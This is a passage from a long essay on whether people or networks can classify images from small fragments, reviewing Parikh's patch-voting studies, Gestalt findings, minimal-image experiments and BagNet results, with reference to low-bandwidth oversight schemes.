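A report on one of Parikh's squares, which are about 43 by 43 pixels, can take up to 756 bits, compared with 1,849 for the square itself. The square has 168 pixels on its border, so recording which are black takes 168 bits. In a black-and-white picture, at most 84 separate lines can reach the border, because each needs a gap beside it, and naming each line takes 7 bits. Most drawings need far fewer bits, and the saving grows with the size of the fragment, because the border grows in proportion to the side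 length and the area in proportion to the side length squared.

Even so, 756 bits is far more than a low-bandwidth overseer may read. Christiano was comfortable with up to 10⁸ possible inputs, which is about 27 bits, and worried about 10³⁰, which is about 100 bits. The merging would also have to be split into small steps such as "A touches C, so write A wherever the list has C".

Merging is also much more sensitive to individual mistakes than voting. One careless voter among 35 shifts the total slightly, but one worker who overlooks a gap a single pixel wide can turn two pieces into one. If 36 workers each report correctly 99% of the time and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the answer is right only about 70% of the time. Having three people report on each square and taking the majority raises this to about 99%, if their mistakes are independent. Voting is therefore still useful in merging,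 for deciding what each fragment contains.

### Working out what to report

In these examples it was easy to see what the workers should report. Engineers who combine readings from separate sensors have studied how hard this is in general. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended standard detection theory to the case where no one place has all the readings. In the basic problem, two sensors each take a reading and choose between two hypotheses, such as target or no target. In the version with a fusion centre, each sensor sends one bit to the centre, which makes the decision.

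If the sensors' readings are independent given the true hypothesis, the best rule for each sensor is to compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold and send a 1 if the ratio is higher. Tsitsiklis credits Tenney and Sandell with establishing this for two sensors. The best threshold for one sensor depends on the other's, so the two must be chosen together, and a sensor's optimal message may be a poor guess on its own. The search is still short, because with 20 possible readings per sensor, each has 21 candidate rules, which gives 441 pairs to try. Tsitsiklis also reports that with four or five possible messages per sensor, the result is sometimes very close to that of a centre that receives all the readings.

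Without independence, the best rules need not be thresholds, and trying every pair of rules in the same example would mean checking about a trillion cases. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. A fast general method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and few computer scientists believe such a method exists. The problem remains NP-complete even when a single observer who saw both readings would never make a mistake. The matching squares are a tiny example of such a case, though the right messages there are easy to guess.

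Workers who see the same thing need not be redundant if someone asks them different questions about it. In an example from Tsitsiklis, two sensors both see the same number from 1 to 4, where a higher number favours the second hypothesis. If both use thresholds, one could report whether the number is above 1 and the other whether it is above 2, but the centre could not then tell 3 from 4. If one sensor instead reports whether the number is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the centre can work out the number exactly. The report about {1, 3} makes no sense as an opinion, because it groups weak evidence with strong, and it is useful only in combination with the other report.

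The hardness result applies to the planner, who has to find good rules for the sensors. Once the rules are found, the sensors can follow them instantly. It is also a worst-case result, as Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledge, and real problems may be easier. They conclude that sending a few more messages than strictly necessary may greatly reduce the planning required. But an overseer who can safely read only a few words at a time has little room for extra messages.

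### From pixels to a smiley face

All of these schemes have one or two rounds of reports. *Getting the Picture*, by the economists Akerlof, Holden and Li (2024), presents a model in which conclusions can build on one another for as long as necessary. In the model, one person looks at a grid of black and white pixels and has to work out whether it shows, say, a smiley face.

The person starts out knowing only the colour of every pixel. They hold each fact as a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s. At each step they load some codewords into working memory, deduce whatever follows from them, and add the conclusions to what they know. Working memory holds only L bits and a single pixel takes one bit, so they can think about at most L pixels at once.

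The person can deduce everything in one step if L is at least the number of pixels, and nothing new if L is 1, because a deduction has to combine two facts. For values in between, what they can deduce depends on the codewords. Suppose a 2-by-2 grid is all white and L = 2. The person can load the two pixels on the left and conclude that the left side is all white, then do the same on the right. If "all white" has a one-bit codeword for a column of two pixels, they can load both conclusions and deduce that the entire grid is white. If the codeword is longer, the two conclusions do not fit into memory together. The person can then learn that each side is white, and likewise the top and bottom, but can never combine these facts.

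Psychologists call this packing of several facts into one short item "chunking". Akerlof and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, who showed people a chess position for five seconds. Experts recalled about 16 of the 24 pieces and novices about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the experts' advantage disappeared. In the model's terms, experts have short codewords for common arrangements.

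The example of measuring a line is closer to the work of fragment workers. Someone who holds all the pixels at once needs L = 3(n + 2) to confirm that a horizontal line of n black pixels has white space all round it, or 36 for a line of ten. They can instead load six pixels at the left end and conclude "a line of length 1 so far, with white to its left". Next they load that conclusion with the three pixels of the next column and conclude "length 2 so far", and so on until they reach white on the right. Six bits are enough for a line of any length. This is a small case of the border-naming repair, because each summary describes an unfinished line that runs off the edge of the region.

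The six-bit figure slightly understates the memory needed. The summary for "length 7 so far" can be one bit long only because the model gives each size of region its own set of codewords. The person can then work out the length of the line from the size of the region, and the model doesn't count the memory they use to keep track of the region. Akerlof and colleagues note that if one set of codewords had to serve every size, the memory required would grow with the logarithm of n. That is still very little, but separate workers would need it, because somebody has to tell them which region a summary describes.

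We can replace the person in this model with a line of workers who share a notebook. Each worker loads a few entries, writes down a conclusion and leaves. The result from Akerlof and colleagues then means that these workers can recognise some patterns that none of them could take in whole, as long as short summaries exist for the right intermediate parts. For a smiley face, these summaries might be "two eyes" and "a mouth that curves up".

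The model leaves open the two questions that matter most to anyone designing such a scheme. Akerlof and colleagues ask whether some sequence of steps leads to the answer, but not how the person would find it. They also take the codewords as given, though they prove that the best set depends on the task. Only two codewords can be one bit long, so a set that gives lines short descriptions gives something else longer ones. Their example is a column of 100 pixels with L = 2. If the task is to identify one particular picture, chosen in advance, some set of codewords makes it possible. No set works for every picture, because two one-bit codewords and their regions can be combined in only about 100 million ways, and there are about 10³⁰ pictures.

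In a second version of the model, people may jump to conclusions. They accept a codeword if it holds for a large enough share of the pictures consistent with what is in memory, and drop it if the share falls too low. This lets them recognise a face from part of the grid, but they can also be wrong, and the order in which they look now matters. With the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, a person who starts on the right may settle on "rabbit", read the shapes on the left as ears, and take the ears as confirmation. Someone who starts on the left may settle on "duck" just as firmly.

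A person may also end up with "duck's bill" for the left half and "rabbit's head" for the right, and never notice the conflict because the two facts do not fit into memory together. This is the more worrying outcome for separate workers, since a notebook of confident labels can contain a contradiction that no single reader can see. The model shows only that this can happen. The proof uses a two-pixel picture and a person who accepts any claim that fits at least 1% of the remaining possibilities, and any overseer should be far less credulous than that.

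## How much can people recognise from pieces of a picture?

Adding up separate judgments must fail for the matching squares and the connected figure. Those two examples don't show how often ordinary pictures pose the same problem, or how much a person can recognise from part of one. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, usually by showing one observer less than the whole picture and measuring how much worse they recognise it.

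### Wholes and sums

In 1912 the psychologist Max Wertheimer showed people two white strips on a dark background, one after the other. With a gap of about 200 milliseconds, people saw one strip and then the other. At about 30 milliseconds they saw both at once. At about 60 they saw a single strip move, and could not tell this from real movement. When Wertheimer shortened the gap slightly, people who had watched many times saw movement but no moving object. He tested only three people, but reported that the effect appeared every time.

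If one worker watches the left strip and another watches the right, each sees only a flash. The movement is a relational pattern, meaning that it exists only in how the fragments relate to each other, here through the short delay between the flashes. A tune is another example. Christian von Ehrenfels pointed out in 1890 that people recognise a melody in a new key even when none of its notes match the original, so a worker who hears one note can't identify the tune from it.

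Wertheimer and his colleagues Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka built a school of psychology on such observations and named it after the German word *Gestalt*, meaning shape or form. They held that people perceive structured wholes first, instead of assembling them from small sensations. Koffka wrote that the whole is "something else than the sum of its parts", because he thought that adding parts up was meaningless. Wagemans, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in the second part of *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*, prefer his wording to the popular version, that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, which they call inaccurate. If Koffka was right, Parikh's tally of votes has little to do with how people see a scene such as a gym.

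Wertheimer also listed what makes separate elements seem to belong together. People group elements that are close together (proximity), look alike (similarity), move together (common fate), continue along a smooth line (good continuation), enclose an area (closure) or are arranged symmetrically (symmetry). These are all relations between elements, so a worker who sees only one dot cannot use any of them.

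Some of the Gestalt programme failed. Köhler thought that electric currents spreading across the visual cortex produced the perceived wholes. Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012), in the first part of the same review, describe how Karl Lashley and two colleagues tested this in 1951 by inserting metal strips and pins into monkeys' brains to short-circuit the currents. The monkeys could still tell apart the shapes they had learned. Roger Sperry and his colleagues got a similar result with cats in 1955, and most scientists considered the theory dead. Critics also complained that Gestalt psychologists offered demonstrations instead of experiments and added a new law for every effect they noticed. The most general law, Prägnanz, holds that perception settles on the best organisation that conditions allow. Van Geert and Wagemans (2023), in *Prägnanz in visual perception*, note that this is useful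 only if someone specifies what "best" means, how perception reaches it and which conditions matter.

The grouping principles lasted much better, and researchers can now measure some of them. When people look at a regular lattice of dots, they see rows whose direction depends on the relative distances between the dots, not on the angles. When proximity and similarity both apply to the same pattern, their effects add. Koffka might have objected to that result, but it doesn't show that workers could group the dots separately, because the effects depend on distances and resemblances between dots, and a worker has to see two dots to judge either.

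Brain research has also moved towards the Gestalt view in one respect. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to a line at a certain angle in a small patch of the scene. These cells seem a lot like Parikh's workers, but they receive signals from each other, and later recordings, which Wagemans and colleagues review, showed that a cell's response also depends on what lies outside its patch.

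### When the whole is easier than its parts

The psychologist Wendell Garner devised a test of whether people perceive two properties separately, in which they judge one property quickly while the other varies at random. Colour and shape pass because people can call a figure red or green just as fast whether or not its shape keeps changing. Wagemans and colleagues write that for such properties, the whole does resemble the sum of its parts. The hue and saturation of a colour chip fail because variation in one slows judgments of the other.

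When people are shown one of the bracket pairs "((", "()", ")(" and "))", they do better at judgments that need both brackets than at judgments about only one. Deciding whether the two brackets curve the same way has the same form as the problem of the two matching squares, so no sum of separate scores can answer it. People still find it easier than judging one bracket, presumably because "()" looks closed and ")(" does not, and people notice closure and symmetry directly.

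James Pomerantz and two colleagues found an even larger effect in 1977. They asked people to find the one diagonal line among several that leaned the other way. Then they added an identical L-shaped corner to every line, which turned the lines into triangles and arrows, and people found the odd one more than twice as fast. This is surprising because adding the same thing to every item normally slows the search. Finding a B among As, for example, takes longer if every letter has a C beside it. Shifting the lines and corners slightly, so that they no longer formed triangles and arrows, removed the advantage. Each corner by itself has a log-likelihood ratio of exactly zero, since every item has the same one, so it would not affect the result of an adding rule.

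A worker who saw only the diagonal lines could still find the odd one, though more slowly, because those lines contain all the information needed. Experiments of this kind measure how fast people are, or how much one part interferes with another, and people can be faster with a whole even when each part contains the answer. The results are therefore good evidence that people process wholes efficiently, but weaker evidence that fragments are insufficient.

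David Navon's 1977 experiments on large letters made of small ones, such as an H made of many small S's, are probably the best-known case. People named the large letter faster than the small ones. A conflicting large letter slowed them down when they named the small ones, but conflicting small letters hardly affected their naming of the large one. Navon concluded that people take in the overall form first. Later experiments found that the large letter's advantage shrinks or reverses when it fills more of the visual field or consists of only a few widely spaced small letters. A letter's apparent size seems to matter at least as much as whether it is the whole or a part.

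Faces are the other standard example. In 1987 Andrew Young, Deborah Hellawell and Dennis Hay joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the person in the top half. People were slower when the two halves lined up and looked like a single new face than when one half was shifted to the side. Turning the faces upside down removed the difference. The top half was the same in every case, so the added bottom half was interfering with recognition. Splitting the picture would help here, because a worker who saw only the top half would not be affected by the bottom half. Someone combining the workers' reports might also discover that the halves belong to different people, which a person looking at the whole picture can easily miss.

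Researchers have since argued about how to measure this effect, and studies of whether people who show it strongly are also better at recognising faces have had mixed results. It is safe to conclude that people combine the parts of an upright face involuntarily, but not that they need to do so to recognise someone.

### Cutting until nobody can tell

A more direct way to test whether fragments are enough is to keep shrinking a picture until people fail to recognise it. Shimon Ullman and colleagues did this in 2016 with ten greyscale pictures, cropping or blurring each one a little at a time. They showed each new version to someone who had not seen the earlier ones, because anyone who had seen a larger piece would remember what it was. They stopped when they reached a piece that enough people could still name, but too few could name any slightly smaller version of it. In *Laconic Image Classification*,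 Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020) attribute the small number of pictures to the difficulty of finding such pieces.

At that point, a small change to the piece could drastically affect whether people recognised it. The procedure guarantees only that recognition falls below the threshold at the last step, which could also happen with a gradual decline, so the steepness of the drop is the finding. Some of that steepness may come from the search, which selects pieces whose every smaller version fails and so tends to find those where recognition drops most sharply.

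Ullman and colleagues also gave the pieces to neural networks, and the networks of the time could not recognise them accurately. Srivastava and colleagues later found a great many regions of pictures, some of them large, where a small change in size made a network much less accurate. Since networks also show these sharp drops, the drop in people may not mean that they use the smallest recognisable pieces in some special way. As a picture shrinks, though, people and networks apparently reach the drop at different points.

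Most people may be able to name what is in one square and hardly anyone what is in another that shares nearly all its pixels. This matters for anyone who plans to cut pictures up on a fixed grid, as Parikh did, because moving the whole grid a few pixels to the left could change which of the 36 workers has anything useful to say. The experimenter could not predict this from the size of the squares.

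### Through a window the width of a finger

The observers described so far were given only one fragment. Loomis, Klatzky and Lederman (1991), in *Similarity of tactual and visual picture recognition with limited field of view*, let people examine the whole picture, but only a little at a time. They wanted to know why people struggle to identify raised line drawings by touch, and suspected the cause was the small area a fingertip covers.

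In the touch condition, people felt raised drawings of common objects with one index finger, or with the index and middle fingers together. In the visual condition, they moved an electronic pen over a tablet while a screen showed the part of the drawing under the pen. The drawing appeared to slide behind a stationary window, whose width the experimenters varied to imitate one finger or two. With the narrow window, people recognised the drawings about as well by sight as by touch. Doubling the window's width helped them considerably, but using a second finger made little difference to recognition by touch.

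These people could move the pen anywhere on the drawing and go back over a line they had lost. They also knew where their hand was, and so roughly how the pieces fitted together. They lacked only the ability to see the pieces at the same time, and that was enough to make recognition by sight no better than recognition by touch. In the model by Akerlof and colleagues, the problem would be working memory, because a short stretch of curve has no convenient short name, and it is hard to remember twenty of them along with their positions.

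Separate workers would be worse off in most ways, since each would get only one view through the window, with no say in where to look next and no memory of earlier views. Their one advantage is that they can write things down. If each person in the experiment had copied every view onto the right spot on a sheet of paper, they could have looked at the sheet and recognised a teapot. A group of workers can build up such a copy too, but someone then has to look at it, which the rules forbid a low-bandwidth overseer from doing.

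### Keeping the layout and losing the detail

A picture can also lose its detail but keep its layout. Antonio Torralba showed 28 people 240 photographs of scenes that he had reduced to as few as 4 by 4 pixels and then enlarged to the same size. They chose among 12 kinds of scene, such as kitchen, office, forest or beach, so guessing would have been right 8.3% of the time. With 32 by 32 colour pixels, they were right 81.8% of the time. *How Low Can You Go?* by Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019) set out to extend this experiment.

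That is 1,024 pixels for the entire scene, a little over half as many as in one of Parikh's squares, which might show only floor. An observer limited to about a thousand pixels should clearly spread them over the whole room. A small, blurry picture seems to preserve much of the gist, the overall impression that people form in a fraction of a second before they search for anything in particular. Searston and colleagues mention that radiologists can use a similar half-second impression to spot abnormal mammograms at better than chance.

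The advantage does not last down to the sizes that a low-bandwidth overseer could read. With 4 by 4 colour pixels, Torralba's participants were right only 18.4% of the time. A 16-pixel image in 4-bit grey has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible forms, well inside the range where Christiano was unsure about safety, and colour pixels carry more information. So an overseer could perhaps view an entire scene at once without much risk of manipulation, but would usually misidentify it.

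People can recognise a face at lower resolution if they already know it. Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz reported in 1973 that a familiar face such as the Mona Lisa's is recognisable at 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 in all. This is easier than it sounds, because the viewer only has to pick among faces they know well.

Searston and colleagues reduced images of birds (hawks and owls), faces (men and women) and paintings (cubist and impressionist) to eight sizes, the smallest a single pixel. In one experiment, 50 students looked at 12 images for four seconds each. They then looked at a second set of 12, half of them repeated from the first, and said which they had seen before. In another experiment, 50 other students saw two images side by side and said whether both came from the same category, without learning what the categories were. In the table, a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

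| Image size in pixels | Have you seen this image before? | Are these two from the same category? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The score of 0.66 for one pixel is less remarkable than it sounds, because the students only had to look at 12 plain coloured squares and later recognise some of the colours. They didn't need to know that a brown square came from a picture of an owl. Searston and colleagues stress this because they wanted to show that people can remember an image without knowing what it depicts. When recognition is split among workers, the question is almost always what the thing is, so the column on categories is more relevant.

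The scores were low. With a single pixel, the standard statistical test could not distinguish the students from people guessing, although a second test that assumes less about the data barely could. With four pixels they were reliably better than chance, at 0.56. Searston and colleagues describe this as telling a Monet from a Picasso from four pixels, which is true, but the advantage over chance was slight. The students reached only 0.73 even at 128 by 128, where anyone can tell an owl from a hawk. They had not been told which differences mattered, and two hawks of different species may well look like two categories. Students who knew the categories would probably have done better at every size.

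Searston and colleagues attribute the results to global properties spread across each image, but their smallest images may not capture those properties. The team shrank the images by nearest-neighbour sampling, which ordinarily keeps one original pixel from each block and discards the rest without averaging. If it worked that way here, the one-pixel image is strictly a fragment. It shows the colour of a single spot and gives information about the rest of the picture only as far as the rest resembles that spot. Four such spots would then give a worker slight but real evidence about the category. Evidence that each fragment carries by itself is additive, so it can be summed over many workers.

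### Cropping against blurring

A crop and a blurred picture with the same number of pixels may hold different amounts of information, so Carrasco and colleagues compared images by their compressed file size. They took 300 pictures in 20 everyday classes, such as bear, dog, fungus and vehicle, and reduced them by cropping, lowering the resolution or using fewer colours. They then looked for the smallest file that still led to the right answer for each picture and each kind of reduction.

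The experimenters tested four neural networks by starting with the full picture and reducing it until any further reduction made the network wrong. This doesn't work with people, because they remember the full picture. Instead, each person started with a single pixel from the centre and could add to it until they felt able to name the class. The experimenters recruited participants through a university forum and social media, and recorded 423 sessions with 1,722 answers, of which 1,340 were correct.

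People needed only 54% to 59% as much information as the best network when the pictures lost colour or resolution, but 143% as much when the pictures lost their surroundings. Carrasco and colleagues suggest that people rely on form and context, while these networks, which date from the 2010s and were trained only on full-quality pictures, relied more on the texture of small regions. If so, the networks would be better than people at recognising fragments, at least for classes with a distinctive texture.

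The 143% figure should be treated with caution, however. A person who starts at the central pixel and expands the crop may have to reveal a lot of grass before reaching the dog. People also seem to have struggled with the controls. They used more information when they could adjust colour, resolution and cropping together than when they could adjust colour alone, which should not happen if they were using the controls well. Carrasco and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

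A second experiment helps to separate the difficulty of recognising a crop from that of finding a good one. Carrasco and colleagues showed people the smallest crops that the networks had needed. People correctly named 76% of the best network's crops and between 82% and 87% of those from the other three; guessing would have given 5%. The experimenters had excluded participants who scored far below a trusted control group, which raises these numbers somewhat. The best network's crops were smaller on average, by file size, than the ones people had chosen, so people could usually recognise the dog from a smaller piece than they had asked for when a network chose it.

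The network had a large advantage in choosing crops because it started from the full picture and could try one after another. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than 274 billion rectangular crops, so Carrasco and colleagues had to use a shortcut that settles for a good crop without checking them all. An honest debater could also search the full picture for a good crop to show a judge. The people who built outwards from the centre were like a crowd whose fragments are chosen by a fixed rule.

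Conversely, networks did badly on the images that people had found sufficient. The best network was right on only 29% of the low-resolution images and 42% of the crops. An image that is just enough for one observer can be too little for another, so experimenters need to test whether a fragment is big enough on the kind of worker who will see it.

### What depends on the layout

The number of pixels in a fragment is therefore a poor guide to how much a worker can do with it. A thousand pixels spread thinly over a room are usually enough to name the room, while nearly twice as many from a patch of its floor may not be. Most people can recognise a dog from a well-chosen crop, but perhaps not from one that misses its head by a few rows. The question the worker has to answer matters at least as much. With Navon's letters, for example, a worker who sees a single small S can say that the small letters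 are S's, assuming they are all alike, but can't tell that together they form an H, and fifty workers who all see an S know no more than one does.

Losing the layout harms recognition most when the parts look much alike and their arrangement determines the answer. This is true of line drawings, where a short curved stroke might belong to a teapot, a face or a wheel, and of symmetry, closure and the large letters. Faces are harder to classify. The experiment with joined halves indicates that people use the arrangement, but they could still name the top half when the bottom half belonged to someone else, so a wrong arrangement does not prevent recognition.

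Recognition from fragments suffers least when colour, texture or a single part is enough to identify the picture, as the pedal of an exercise bike is for a gym. People can recognise scenes such as kitchens and beaches in blurred pictures, because the layout survives, and in sharp fragments that happen to include a telltale object, such as a kitchen's stove.

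## How accurately do votes on separate patches classify an image?

Workers in Parikh's experiment labelled squares that had not been selected for being informative. A well-chosen crop can show the exercise bike that identifies a gym, but these squares often showed floor, wall or sky. To test whether such labels combine into the right answer, Parikh also showed people each full photograph in two versions, one intact and one with its squares in random order. A person looking at the shuffled version sees every square but not the original layout. If a vote over single squares is less accurate than that person, then dividing the squares among workers itself reduces accuracy.

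### Shuffled scenes

In 1972 Irving Biederman cut photographs of real scenes into pieces and jumbled them. Bar and Ullman describe this as a way to investigate how spatial relations among objects matter. People recognised an object less well in a jumbled scene than in a coherent one.

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, listed five relations between an object and its surroundings: it interrupts the background, rests on a surface, belongs in that kind of scene, sits in a likely position and has a familiar size relative to other things. Shuffling the squares of an image disrupts the likely positions and much of the support, since a cup and its table may land in opposite corners. The picture still contains the same objects, so a stove suggests a kitchen wherever its square ends up. A vote over squares depends mostly on which objects are present.

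Parikh asked about the whole picture rather than one object in it. She used 50 photographs of each of eight kinds of outdoor scene (such as coast, forest, street and mountain), the eight kinds of room, and six kinds of object (aeroplane, rear of a car, face, ketch, motorbike and watch). To decide how finely to cut the pictures, she shuffled the outdoor scenes on grids from 6 by 6 up to 64 by 64. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 12 by 12, so she used that grid for outdoor scenes. Similar tests led her to 12 by 12 for the objects and 6 by 6 for the rooms. An outdoor square is therefore about 21 pixels wide and has a quarter of the area of an indoor one.

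She picked the point just before people began to fail, so that easy and hard tasks would be comparable. Her results apply to squares near that limit. She left open whether people would switch to a cleverer strategy than voting if the squares were smaller.

Removing three quarters of the squares from outdoor images made little difference to people's accuracy. When black gaps replaced the missing squares, accuracy fell by an amount that could easily be chance. When Parikh closed the gaps, accuracy was higher than with all 144 squares, perhaps because the remaining squares appeared larger. One patch of forest looks much like the next, so the extra squares mostly repeated the same evidence. Parikh also took this result as a sign that people do not mentally reassemble the picture, which would be very hard with most of it missing.

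### A vote that repeats people's mistakes

Before collecting labels for single squares, Parikh discarded any photograph that even one of ten people mislabelled when it was intact, because some photographs fit two categories, such as "street" and "inside city". She kept only shuffled versions whose most popular label had at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. She also kept no more than seven correctly labelled and five incorrectly labelled pictures from each category. This left 160 pictures, and for 28 of them the most popular label was wrong. People then made about 58,000 judgments to label the squares of these pictures one at a time.

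People labelled single squares better than chance, but far less accurately than they labelled shuffled or intact pictures. They found the object pictures easiest to recognise, but were least accurate on single squares from them. Many of those photographs have a plain background, and a square of empty background doesn't show whether the object was a watch or a motorbike.

Adding up the votes across the squares largely made up for this. The winning label matched the most popular label for the shuffled picture about as often as an individual viewer's label did. The vote also tended to make the same mistakes as people on the 28 pictures they got wrong. A simpler rule, which used only the square that workers agreed on most, did better than guessing but could not reliably predict people's labels.

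Once the layout was gone, giving the squares to separate workers seems to have reduced accuracy little or no further, but it was much more expensive. A vote of 360 judgments cost $1.80 and predicted the popular label about as well as one person who was paid half a cent to look at the shuffled picture.

Shuffling caused the loss. In all three sets, people were reliably less accurate on shuffled pictures than on intact ones, so a vote that imitates them loses accuracy too. Pictures were selected only if all ten people had labelled them correctly when intact, but on the 160 selected, a vote that perfectly copied the popular labels for the shuffled versions would be right only 82% of the time. That figure depends on the caps of seven and five, so it is not an estimate for ordinary photographs. The filter also removed the pictures on which viewers disagreed, which would have been the hardest to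 predict.

Parikh also considered more elaborate explanations, including one from Vogel and colleagues that people first name what each square contains, such as water, sky or vegetation, and then infer the scene from the mixture. She argued that a more complicated model is unnecessary if a plain vote predicts people's labels as well as people predict each other's. This is reasonable, but she did not run the Vogel model on the same pictures, and it might have predicted the labels equally well.

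Her workers also had only six or eight labels to choose from, so a weak hint helped more than it would with many labels. She expects that telling makes and models of car apart would require much larger pieces, while forests and sunsets might be recognizable from much smaller ones. Borji and Itti, in *Human vs. computer in scene and object recognition*, reused her pictures and also ran software on collections with more categories. The programs mostly worked by counting small local patterns, such as edges in various directions. On collections with 6 to 15 kinds of scene, the best of them were right more than 70% of the time. With 397 kinds, the best single method was right 27.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. Some of that drop probably comes from having at most 50 training pictures for each kind, and counting patterns is not quite the same as voting. Still, a scheme that works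 with eight labels may well fail with hundreds.

### Software that votes

Parikh also had a program vote on the squares. It described each square with 120 numbers recording the average colour and the strength of edges in each quarter. It then found the most similar of 500 typical squares, known as visual words, and looked up how often that type had come from each category in a separate set of training photographs. Those proportions were the square's votes.

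The program was about as accurate as people on single squares. Its votes also matched people's accuracy on shuffled pictures of outdoor scenes and objects, even on the full, unfiltered sets. Indoor squares vary more, and she thought a larger vocabulary of visual words might help there. Since a simple program could already use local evidence about as well as people, she concluded that researchers should work on layout.

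In another of her studies, however, people were much better than software at recognising parts of things from small patches. She suggests that a patch may be enough for a person to recognise a part but not a scene. If so, her workers might have contributed more by naming what they saw than by guessing the room, although somebody would then have to combine their descriptions instead of counting votes.

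### From patches to a thousand classes

Eight years later, neural networks had overtaken programs like hers. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how accurately a network could classify images if it could only add up evidence from small patches. The best networks at the time received the whole picture, and it was natural to assume that they used it as a whole.

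Brendel and Bethge started with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, or CNN. Each layer of a CNN combines values from a small neighbourhood, often 3 by 3, so later layers draw on wider areas of the picture. They replaced most of the 3-by-3 steps with 1-by-1 steps, which don't use neighbouring positions. In the three versions they built, each output of the last layer depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. They called these networks BagNets, after an older family of programs that treat a picture as a bag of local features and ignore where each one came from.

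A BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 numbers and uses them to score every class. It averages the scores over all the patches and picks the class with the highest average. This closely resembles the scheme with the Mechanical Turk workers, except that the patches overlap and each one gets a score for every class instead of a single label. The network learns the scores from feedback on the averaged answer, so it can partly allow for repetition between neighbouring patches.

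The test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each BagNet's first guess is right. The last row gives the approximate figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 of the time.

| Widest area behind any one score | Share of the picture (224 × 224 pixels) | First guess right |
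|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.16% | 41.4% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% |
| whole picture | 100% | about 76% |

Researchers often count an answer as right if the true class is among a network's five best guesses. By that measure, the 17-pixel version scored 80.5%, the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom. The 33-pixel version scored 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, a full-view network from 2014. The best bag-of-features programs from before deep learning reached about 75%.

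The 17-pixel patch covers about the same fraction of its image as one of the outdoor squares that people labelled, and the 33-pixel patch covers a slightly smaller fraction than an indoor square. None of the three sizes is small enough for a low-bandwidth overseer. Even the 9-pixel patch contains 81 colour pixels, and Christiano was already worried about 25 grey ones.

The scores can also be reduced to a yes or no for each class with little loss of accuracy. Brendel and Bethge replaced each score from the 33-pixel version with a 1 if it passed a threshold and a 0 otherwise. With a suitable threshold, accuracy on the five-guess measure stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. Each patch still supplies 1,000 bits, while the Mechanical Turk workers sent only three.

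The patches that counted most for each class were not always ones a person would pick. For the tench, a large fish, the network relied on fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the photograph. It recognised book jackets mainly by their text, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites. It labelled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the green edges of some sliced cucumber. A person who saw only the fingers would be unlikely to say "tench", but the network had learned the link from a huge number of photographs that people had labelled after seeing the whole image.

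These mistakes are easy to trace, which was a main aim of the method. An overseer can see how much each patch added to the answer, and so can discover that most of the evidence came from the fingers. But Brendel and Bethge note that adding up patches also gives a picture of five unconnected wheels more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

### Whether full-view networks do the same

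Brendel and Bethge suspected that networks that see the whole image also mostly add up local evidence. To test this, they blanked out patches one at a time and measured how much the evidence for a class dropped, then blanked out the same patches together. If a network only adds, the separate drops must sum to the joint drop. For VGG-16, the sum and the joint drop agreed closely when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Newer and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts of the image.

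They also scrambled photographs into textures that keep the local patterns but lose the overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy on the five-guess measure fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder. They concluded that ordinary networks follow "at least in part" a bag-of-features strategy, since small local features are enough to do well on ImageNet.

The same year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, reported that CNNs trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They used pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. According to Doshi and colleagues, people classified these pictures by outline about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 classified them by texture 70% to 80% of the time.

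Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) think this test was unfair to the networks, as they explain in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up most of the picture, and it often included recognisable bits of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

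Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time from ordinary photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To remove shape, they cut the pictures into squares and shuffled them, as in the 2011 study. Their 20 participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. People kept 96.5% of their original accuracy on a 3-by-3 grid and 76.3% on a 6-by-6 grid, where their score fell from 96.9% to about 74%. If the 2011 result carries over, separate workers voting on the 37-pixel squares of the 6-by-6 grid would score near 74%, though they might do better with unlimited time.

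A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy on the coarse grid but only 28% on the fine one. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture, it kept 80%. They therefore argue that such networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, rather than texture.

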